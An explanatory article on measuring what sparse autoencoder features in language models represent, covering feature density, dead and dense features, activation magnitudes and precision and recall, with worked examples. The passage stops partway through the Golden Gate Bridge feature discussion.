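# Evaluating what sparse autoencoder features represent: how often they fire, how strongly, and what they predict

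## What a sparse autoencoder feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. They call the units of the dictionary features, or sometimes latents, and hope that each one stands for something a person could name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a language model with a single layer. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Researchers need measurements to determine whether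 a given feature stands for what its label suggests.

### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents it as a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector has 512 entries in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied and thousands in larger models. It depends on the token and the text before it, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. The vector also changes from layer to layer, so researchers usually train a separate SAE for every layer they want to study (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*), and each feature therefore belongs to one layer of one model.

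The obvious way to read an activation vector is one number at a time. In some layers each number is the output of a single neuron, and one can collect the texts on which that neuron is most active and look for what they have in common. Often they have very little in common. One neuron in the small model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. (How far this rules out reading neurons directly is in dispute: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features.)

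The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent many more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, though properties whose directions overlap interfere with each other when they occur together. If every property is rare, there is little interference. In the simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each property was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

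Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that they appear when orthogonal directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues found them in models that could activate only one neuron at a time, where superposition is impossible. Some properties may not have a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which interpretable properties have a more complicated geometry. An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, so it can presumably capture such a property only in pieces.

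### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose, then, that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a great many. The task is to find out which directions are in the sum and how much of each. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector x into one number per feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a matrix with one row for each feature, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The i-th entry, f_i(x), is the activation of feature i. When it is above zero the feature fires, and its size is the magnitude of the firing. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that fired:

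x̂ = b_d + f_1(x)·d_1 + f_2(x)·d_2 + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Here d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The number of features, M, is larger than the number of entries in x. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely had 4,096 features for 512 neurons.

Training adjusts all of these weights over billions of activation vectors so as to make the following loss small:

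loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_M(x))

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with every unit of activation and so drives most activations to zero, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to error. With this loss alone, halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation by the length of its direction. Under either convention, a feature with a magnitude of 2 adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction.

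The L1 penalty silences features that should not fire, but it also lowers the activations of those that should. Several later designs avoid this by separating whether a feature fires from how strongly it fires. The TopK SAE (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token. The BatchTopK SAE (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. The JumpReLU SAE (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*) gives each feature a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations. The Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level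 Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*) trains nested dictionaries, each of which must rebuild the vector without the features outside it, so the smallest dictionary has to hold the most general features.

### A worked example

Take the activation vector x = (2.5, 0.6, 1.0) and an SAE with four features, whose decoder directions are

d_1 = (1, 0, 0), d_2 = (0, 1, 0), d_3 = (0, 0, 1), d_4 = (−0.6, −0.8, 0).

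Let b_d = (0.5, 0.5, 0), let every entry of b_e be −0.2, and let each row of W_e equal the matching decoder direction. Subtracting b_d from x leaves (2.0, 0.1, 1.0), and the encoder gives:

| Feature | Row of W_e times (x − b_d) | After adding −0.2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −1.28 | −1.48 | 0 |

Features 1 and 3 fire. The reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 1.8·(1, 0, 0) + 0.8·(0, 0, 1) = (2.3, 0.5, 0.8), which misses x by (0.2, 0.1, 0.2). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09.

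Four directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, and feature 4 overlaps with features 1 and 2. The −1.28 in its row is interference, nearly all of it from the part of x that belongs to feature 1, and ReLU removes it. The small reconstruction errors result from the sparsity penalty, which is weighted by λ. With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.09 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.13. If b_e were zero, features 1, 2 and 3 would all fire and the reconstruction would be exact, but the loss would rise to 0.4 × 3.1 = 1.24. Training would therefore lead to the sparser, slightly inaccurate reconstruction, in which feature 2 stays off and the other two magnitudes are 0.2 too low.

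### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Researchers commonly use three numbers to describe an SAE as a whole. The first, L0, is the average number of features active per token. The token in the example has two active features. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues each had at least one million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction with a crude guess, the average activation vector of the dataset:

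explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of x̂) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

If an SAE's squared error averages 0.09 over many tokens and the crude guess's averages 0.30, the explained variance is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet. Some papers report the complement, called the fraction of variance unexplained.

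Loss recovered puts the reconstruction to use. One runs the language model with x̂ in place of x and records its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, define the score as

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

where H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H_SAE the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H_0 the loss when the whole activation vector is set to zero. With losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0 respectively, the score is (3.2 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.975. The comparison is a lenient one, since, as Gao and colleagues note, zeroing the vector can do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. In any case all three numbers concern the dictionary as a whole, and an SAE can do well on them without any particular feature having a clear meaning.

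### Precision and recall

For a single feature, one usually wants to compare its firing with a concept, meaning a property of text that a person can name. Suppose that a sample of one million tokens contains 1,000 in Arabic script, and that a feature fires on 800 tokens, 600 of them Arabic:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Feature does not fire | 400 | 998,800 | 999,200 |
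| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings where the concept is present, here 600/800 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences where the feature fires, here 600/1,000 = 0.60.

Anthropic's papers call recall "sensitivity", as statisticians do, but they call precision "specificity", which in statistics means the true-negative rate, the share of concept-free tokens on which the feature stays off. In the table that rate is 998,800/999,000, or 99.98 per cent, even though a quarter of the feature's firings are on tokens without the concept. For a rare concept, almost any rarely firing feature would have a true-negative rate near 100 per cent, so a reader who takes "specificity" in its statistical sense will misjudge what Bricken and colleagues or Templeton and colleagues measured.

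Precision and recall can also be confusing because Gao and colleagues apply them to a written explanation of a feature, which they treat as a predictor of when the feature fires. An explanation that is too broad covers nearly all of the firings and much else, so it has high recall and low precision. If we instead treat the feature as a detector of what the explanation describes, the two measures swap, and the feature has high precision and low recall.

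### No list of true features

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse activation, but it does not measure whether features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues describe reconstruction and sparsity as proxies that researchers optimise because no labels exist for a language model's internal features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for judging autoencoders, as test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, but did not find one. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally match how interpretable the features seemed. Runs with hundreds of features active per token could score better than much sparser ones. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss instead, which they call useful but imperfect.

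Sparse, accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee informative features. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each, but nobody would learn anything from it. Bussmann and colleagues demonstrated a more realistic failure in their Matryoshka work. They built synthetic data from ground-truth features, which were directions they had chosen themselves. Some features were parents and others were children, and a child never occurred without its parent, much as every comma is a punctuation mark. They then trained an ordinary SAE with as many units as there were ground-truth features. The unit for a parent stopped firing whenever one of its children was present. This reduces the sparsity penalty, because the child's unit can include the parent's direction in its own, so one unit fires instead of two. The researchers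 could recognise the result as wrong only because they had made the data and knew its true features, which nobody knows for a language model.

Researchers have not settled what such a list would contain. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for the properties that a network itself represents. The word is now also used for the units of an SAE, which tends to imply that the two are the same. Elhage and colleagues considered defining the network's features as arbitrary functions of the input, or as properties that humans can understand. They leaned towards defining them as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they acknowledge that this is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact.

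So the evidence has to come from how each feature behaves. We can measure how many tokens it fires on, and which ones. We can also measure how strongly it fires, since weak activations may occur on different text from strong ones. Finally, we can examine which next tokens the model assigns high probability to when the feature fires, and how its predictions change if the feature is removed. A standard SAE is trained without using the model's output. If a feature that fires on Arabic text also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the SAE was not trained to produce that match, so Bricken and colleagues treat such effects as a check on the features they found.

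## How often a feature fires

The density of a feature is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero:

density of feature i = (number of tokens with f_i(x) > 0) / (number of tokens)

A feature that fires on 800 tokens out of one million, like the one in the Arabic example, has a density of 0.0008, or 0.08 per cent. Density is one of the easiest properties to measure, since it needs no labels and nobody has to read the text. Bricken and colleagues used the number of live features and their densities as one of their main guides to how well an autoencoder was working.

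### Densities add up to L0

A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and L0 is the average number of features that fire per token, so the densities of all the features in an SAE sum to its L0. The average density is therefore L0 divided by the number of features, and it falls as the dictionary grows if L0 stays fixed. An SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 100 has an average density of 100/65,536, or 0.15 per cent. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features and fewer than 300 active per token, the average is below one in 100,000.

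Few features have a density close to the average, however. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of density roughly follows a bell curve, which means that most features lie below the average and a few lie far above it. A feature that fires on 40 per cent of tokens contributes as much to L0 as 400 features that each fire on 0.1 per cent. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, densities typically ranged from one in a thousand to one in a million.

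Density also depends on the text used to measure it. A feature for Python syntax will fire more often on a sample that is one-fifth code than on a sample of newspaper articles, so densities from different datasets are not strictly comparable.

### Estimating the density of a rare feature

If a feature fires n times in N tokens, the natural estimate of its density is n/N, with a relative error of roughly 1/√n. The error is about 50 per cent after four firings and about 10 per cent after a hundred.

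A feature that never fires in a sample of N tokens may still have a nonzero density. If its true density is p and the tokens are independent, the probability of no firings is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−pN). This probability is 5 per cent when pN is about 3, so the absence of firings shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the density is below about 3/N. For ten million tokens, the bound is 3e-7. A feature with a density of 1e-7 would fire once on average in that sample, but it has a 37 per cent chance (e^−1) of not firing and so appearing dead. With a hundred million tokens, that chance drops to e^−10, or about one in 22,000.

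Tokens from the same document are not independent, which makes rare features even easier to miss. Suppose a feature for an obscure chess opening fires 20 times in each document that discusses the opening and nowhere else. If its density is 1e-7, it appears in one document per 200 million tokens, so a ten-million-token sample of whole documents will miss it about 95 per cent of the time. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents reduces the problem. Bricken and colleagues took only ten tokens from each context to collect the 100 million tokens behind their feature visualisations.

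### The density histogram and the ultralow cluster

Because densities span several orders of magnitude, researchers plot them as a histogram on a logarithmic scale. Bricken and colleagues used these plots to see how many features a run had recovered and how rare the rarest were. Many of their histograms had two humps, although they had expected every unit to be either a meaningful feature or completely dead. In one run the left hump was near 1e-7 and the right one near 1e-5, with a possible further split in the right hump between 1e-5 and 1e-3. They called the left hump the ultralow density cluster and the right one the high density cluster, although a feature in the high density cluster might fire only once in 100,000 tokens.

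Bricken and colleagues informally inspected the features and found almost all of those in the right hump interpretable and almost none in the left. The two groups also differed in their weights. In some runs with many features and a strong sparsity penalty, the humps overlapped, but the researchers could still separate them by using each feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors alongside its density. With longer training, more of the ultralow-density features stopped firing altogether. The researchers concluded that the left hump was an artefact of training the autoencoder and did not reflect the language model, though they had not found its cause. In their main dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups from their interpretability analyses.

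Neel Nanda found a much larger cluster of rarely firing features in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 features on another one-layer model. None of the features were dead, but about 60 per cent had densities below one in 10,000 and formed a separate cluster. That cutoff is a hundred times higher than the one in a million that Bricken and colleagues used. Nearly all of these features had almost the same encoder direction, with 97.5 per cent having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, but their decoder directions had little in common. On one input, 95 per cent of them fired together. Removing them lowered the share of loss recovered only from 92 to 91 per cent.

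A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, produced a cluster with almost the same encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but could not work out what it meant. Forcing the features to be orthogonal to this direction just produced a new cluster around a different one.

A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these features were still in the process of dying. A feature that contributes nothing to the reconstruction only adds to the sparsity penalty, so training pushes it to fire as rarely as possible. It fires least when its encoder direction leaves nearly all activation vectors on the side where the feature stays off. Every useless feature is under the same pressure, so their encoders end up near the same direction, while nothing pushes their decoders together. A feature's weights change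 only when it fires, so the process slows down as the feature fires less often. This would account for the agreement between seeds, because the best direction depends on the activation vectors and not on the starting weights. It would also explain why a second direction took over when the first was forbidden.

Nanda found the argument persuasive, and I think it is the best explanation available. But dying features should fire less and less often, and in Nanda's run the cluster's firing frequency rose late in training, from below 1e-5 to between about 3e-5 and 1e-4. The run also had a bug in how it scaled the decoder and repeatedly reset rare features, and either might have caused the rise.

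Not all later SAEs have this cluster. Gao and colleagues looked for a second hump in the distribution of feature densities and did not find one. They measured densities on 15 million tokens, on which a feature with a density of 1e-7 would fire once or twice, so their estimates for densities that low are rough. A large cluster would still have shown up as many features with a handful of firings each. Their training method acts on any feature that has not fired for ten million tokens, which probably keeps such a cluster from forming.

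### Dead features

A feature dies when its encoder output is negative on every token. ReLU then sets its activation to zero, and small changes to the weights leave it at zero, so there is no gradient to revive it. The dead feature still takes up space in the dictionary but contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire on a sample of ten million tokens. The share of dead features rose steeply with the size of the dictionary:

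| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Features alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The last eightfold increase in size brought only a little over four times as many live features. Some of the 65 per cent of features counted as dead may just have been rare. A feature that fires once in a hundred million tokens has a 90 per cent chance of being counted as dead by this test.

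The first remedy was to restart dead features during training. At four points in the run, Bricken and colleagues looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They reset each one to point towards an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The resets gave more interpretable features and a lower loss, but each one caused a spike in the loss.

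Gao and colleagues found up to 90 per cent dead features when they took no countermeasures, and adopted two. They started each feature's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. They also added a second loss term, which they call AuxK, that gives dead features something to learn. If e = x − x̂ is the error left by the live features, and ê is an attempt to rebuild that error from the dead features with the highest encoder outputs (typically 512 of them), the total loss becomes

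loss + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. Dead features thus receive a training signal from whatever the rest of the dictionary has missed, at about 10 per cent extra computing cost. In an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4, only 7 per cent were dead by the same ten-million-token test that Templeton and colleagues used.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes dead features as common. How common they are depends a good deal on the model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with the same design, settings and auxiliary losses on two models. Almost none of the features were dead on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but 72 per cent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

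The paper traces the difference to activation vectors with a large average μ, inflated by a few entries with extreme values. Leaving out the offset b_d, one can split the encoder output of a feature with encoder direction w and bias b into a constant and a varying part:

w·x + b = (w·μ + b) + w·(x − μ)

Suppose the varying part stays between −2 and 2. The feature never fires if the constant is −5 and fires on every token if it is 5. Firing depends on the input only when the constant is between −2 and 2. When μ is large, a random direction w is likely to give a large positive or negative constant, so many features are dead or always on before training begins. Centring the activation vectors removes this problem at the start of training.

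Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead features to overlap between the directions in the dictionary. In synthetic data with strongly overlapping directions, a TopK SAE with an L0 of 16 lost 97.7 per cent of its features, against 40.9 per cent for their own design, which adjusts the sparsity penalty for each feature. In SAEs with 131,072 features trained on the open language model Llama 3.1 8B, 80 to 88 per cent of features were dead with TopK and 39 to 55 per cent with their design. However, their design explained less of the variance at an L0 of about 128 (0.47, against 0.66 for TopK). They trained every SAE without an auxiliary loss, so the comparison does not show that their design beats TopK as people normally train it. They suspect that some features remained dead because the run of about 400 million tokens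 was too short to activate highly specialised features.

Other recent results are more encouraging. *Aligned Training* (2026) restricts the weights during training to prevent dead features. It reports almost none on two language models, Pythia and Gemma, where standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features had around 20 per cent. The auxiliary loss also works outside its original setting. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to embeddings for medical search, where each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. With 64 active features per embedding, the loss cut the share of dead features from 29 per cent to 0.4 per cent in a dictionary of 9,216 features.

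Papers define "dead" differently, so their figures may not be comparable. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) counted a feature as dead after only five consecutive batches without a firing, and found that 43 per cent of the features in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 were dead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an activation rate below 0.01 per cent as a possible threshold, but notes that it should vary with the setting. In the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, even the average live feature would fall below that threshold, because fewer than 300 firings per token spread across 12 million live features give an average density of at most 0.0025 per cent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found that features counted as dead during training in its sparsest SAEs still fired occasionally, at intervals longer than the window used to define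 them as dead.

### Dense features

Some features, at the other end of the histogram, fire on a large share of all tokens. Gao and colleagues examined the densest features in a range of SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same ones. The densest fires on about 40 per cent of tokens, and more strongly as the text goes on. The next fires on about 35 per cent and is strongest near the beginning, excluding the first token. The third fires on about 30 per cent, responding to the first token but also firing weakly elsewhere. Another fires on about 20 per cent and is most active on repetitive sequences such as lists of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves, though a random sample of its firings usually shows no pattern.

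Some of these features have an opposite, a second feature whose decoder direction points almost exactly the other way. The first-token and repetition features both always seem to have one. Gao and colleagues reported that the less dense feature in each pair never seemed interpretable. They conjectured that it cancels spurious firings of the denser one and is a symptom of failed optimisation.

Dense features can also result from allowing too many features to be active at once. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with an L0 of 512 on a model whose activation vectors have 768 entries, and got many dense features that were noticeably harder to interpret. An SAE with that many active features can reconstruct activation vectors well from a fixed set of directions that explain the most variance, much as principal component analysis does, so it needs few specialised features.

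Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that the dense features in ordinary SAEs mostly reflect the language model. They studied features with densities above 10 per cent, mainly in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. To measure how common opposite pairs are, they gave each feature i a score:

s_i = the largest value, over all other features j, of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

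If two features have encoder directions with a cosine of −0.97 and decoder directions with a cosine of −0.95, their score is the product, 0.92. Two near-identical features would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked and found none. Most features with densities above 30 per cent scored above 0.9, and the pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma. Sun and colleagues interpret a pair of nearly opposite features as a single line through the activation space. Since a feature's activation cannot be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

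Their main experiment tests whether dense features come from the activation vectors or from the training procedure. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma, found the subspace that its dense features span, and removed that subspace from the activation vectors. An SAE trained on what was left had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training did not eliminate dense features, whose number levelled off early.

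Sun and colleagues then sorted dense features into six classes, each with its own automatic test:

| Class | Test | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph trackers mainly before layer 10, trackers of position in the whole text throughout |
| Context-binding | Steering moves the text towards the feature's current topic in over 75% of the cases where the judged topic changes | Middle layers |
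| Nullspace | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on output tokens | About 40% of dense features at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same letter | 21 features at layer 25, about 20% of the dense ones there |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predict firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Early layers |
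| Principal-component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One opposite pair, found consistently |

Layer 25 has about a hundred dense features, based on the alphabet figures. These make up under 1 per cent of the dictionary but together contribute at least 10 to its L0.

Nullspace features affect the model's output indirectly, although they are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on and mostly promote obscure tokens that rarely appeared in training. Before producing its output, the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length, so a large component in a direction with little direct effect on the output shrinks all the others and makes the next-token prediction more uncertain. Sun and colleagues found a pair of opposite features whose combined activation closely followed the entropy of the model's output, which measures this uncertainty. Removing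 the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed.

The context-binding features are stranger, because what they seem to represent changes from text to text. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one side of a pair, then had a second language model judge whether the continuation resembled passages on which that side had fired. For the most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest that such a pair tracks whichever topic is current and has no fixed meaning, but they could not rule out that it represents some general property too abstract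 to describe.

Some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to get rid of dense features, and Sun and colleagues present their results as a challenge to such efforts. The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense features originate in the activation vectors, but weaker evidence that the language model uses them. A large constant component in the activation vectors would also produce features that are nearly always on, as *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* shows, and these too would disappear if one removed that component's direction. Sun and colleagues found a group of very dense features aligned with the SAE's decoder offset. The entropy and steering experiments are more persuasive evidence that the model uses dense features, because they change the model's output, but they cover only some of the classes.

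The two readings of opposite pairs may both be right, for different pairs. Steering worked in both directions for several pairs in Gemma, which does not fit the idea that one member only compensates for the other, but the uninterpretable opposite of GPT-2's first-token feature fits that idea well. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and they suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Even where the subspace is real, its individual features may not match the quantities the model represents, because the sparsity penalty has little influence on features that fire together most of the time. A penalty that removes all dense features seems likely to discard some real signals along with the noise.

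### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Density is also related to which concepts get a feature. Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept had a feature by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active features on the last token. The model described what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the SAE with 34 million features.

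What made the difference was how often a concept appears in the training text. Chemical elements that the text mentions often almost always had a feature, and those it rarely mentions did not. Templeton and colleagues repeated the analysis for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three SAEs, a concept had a better than even chance of having a feature once its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below

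1 / (number of live features)

For the smallest SAE this is about one in a million, and for the largest about one in 12 million. When the researchers divided out the number of live features, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the amount of training text would have to grow in proportion.

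The researchers suggest a link with Zipf's law, by which the frequency of the nth most common item in a collection is roughly proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary's N live features covered roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts would have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

The rule is approximate, and its inputs are rough. Templeton and colleagues measured a concept's frequency by searching for its name as a separate word, which counts every use of "lead" as a mention of the element. The SAEs and the language model were trained on similar text, so the researchers also could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a feature because the SAE's training text contained too little of it or because the language model's did. For the largest SAE, the number of live features that sets the threshold may also be too low. A feature that fired on average once in 12 million tokens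 would have about a 43 per cent chance of staying silent on the ten-million-token sample used to test for dead features, and the researchers would then have counted it as dead.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state could together identify New York City. A search of the dictionary for a feature that fires only on New York City would then fail, but this would not show that the language model lacks the concept.

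### What density can rule out

Density can show that a proposed label is wrong. Let c be the frequency of a concept and d the density of a feature. The tokens on which the feature fires and the concept is present cannot outnumber either the feature's firings or the concept's occurrences, so

precision ≤ c/d and recall ≤ d/c

Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data. A feature with a density of 20 per cent could therefore have a precision of at most 0.65 per cent as a detector of Arabic, and one that fires on 13 tokens in a million could have a recall of at most 1 per cent. A density of exactly 0.13 per cent would allow perfect precision and recall, but a feature that fires on a random 0.13 per cent of tokens has the same density, so one has to look at the text to tell it from a detector of Arabic.

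Density also does not distinguish weak firings from strong ones. The first-token feature in GPT-2 small fires on about 30 per cent of tokens. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, so only one token in 64 comes first, and at most about 5 per cent of the feature's firings can be on a first token. Its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on first tokens and much smaller everywhere else, but judging it by density alone would make it seem a poor detector of first tokens.

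## How strongly a feature fires

A feature often fires strongly on some kinds of text and weakly on others, so a label that fits the strong firings may be wrong for most of the rest.

### Putting magnitudes on a common scale

Raw activations are comparable across features only if all decoder directions have the same length, as in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues. Otherwise a larger activation can mean a smaller contribution. A feature with an activation of 3 and a decoder direction of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1.5 to the reconstruction, while one with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 2 adds a vector of length 2. The comparable quantity is the product, which Templeton and colleagues report as the feature's activation:

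magnitude = f_i(x) × ‖d_i‖

Magnitudes also depend on the scale of the activation vectors. Doubling all the vectors would double every magnitude, so a threshold of 5 chosen for one SAE may mean something different in another. Templeton and colleagues rescale their activation vectors before training so that the average squared length equals the number of entries in a vector.

Researchers often remove the units by dividing each activation by the feature's maximum on some sample, and they tend to give steering strengths as multiples of that maximum. But the maximum grows with the size of the sample. If a feature's magnitudes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the largest of n firings is on average about ln n + 0.58. That is 7.5 after a thousand firings and 14.4 after a million, so an activation of 5 is 67 per cent of the first maximum and 35 per cent of the second. Even within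 one sample, a common feature's maximum is taken over many more firings than a rare feature's. A high percentile of the firing magnitudes is more stable, provided the feature has fired often enough to estimate it.

### How sampling changes the verdict

To judge a label, a person or a language model reads some of the texts on which the feature fires. The result can depend heavily on how one picks them. Suppose a feature labelled "lighthouses" fires 10,000 times in a sample, with a maximum of 10 and these (invented) figures:

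| Magnitude | Firings | Share about lighthouses | Firings about lighthouses | Average magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 0.5 |
| 2–4 | 1,400 | 30% | 420 | 3 |
| 4–6 | 400 | 70% | 280 | 5 |
| 6–8 | 160 | 95% | 152 | 7 |
| 8–10 | 40 | 100% | 40 | 9 |
| All | 10,000 | 13% | 1,292 | 1.2 |

The 20 strongest examples are all about lighthouses. In a sample drawn equally from the five evenly spaced intervals, 60 per cent of texts are about lighthouses, which is the plain average of the five shares. Sampling equally from five quantiles of 2,000 firings each gives 13 per cent, the same as a random sample of firings. The four weakest quantiles all lie in the lowest interval, where 5 per cent of texts are about lighthouses. The strongest quantile covers everything above 2, and its share is 45 per cent.

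Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from 11 evenly spaced intervals between zero and a feature's maximum activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples and show their other meanings only further down. In their blinded scoring of features, examples from the higher intervals fitted the proposed interpretation better than those from the lower ones. Even spacing works well for finding where along the scale a label stops fitting. It is a poor way to estimate how often the label is right when the feature fires, because the lowest interval gets the same weight as the others even if it holds most of the firings.

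### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known dispute over weak firings concerns a feature from the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They labelled it "the Golden Gate Bridge" and set out to show that the bridge is reliably present in the context when the feature is active. They drew about 1,000 of its activations from the SAE's training data and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score each against the label:

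| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant throughout the context |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related to the context, or related to a part away from the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

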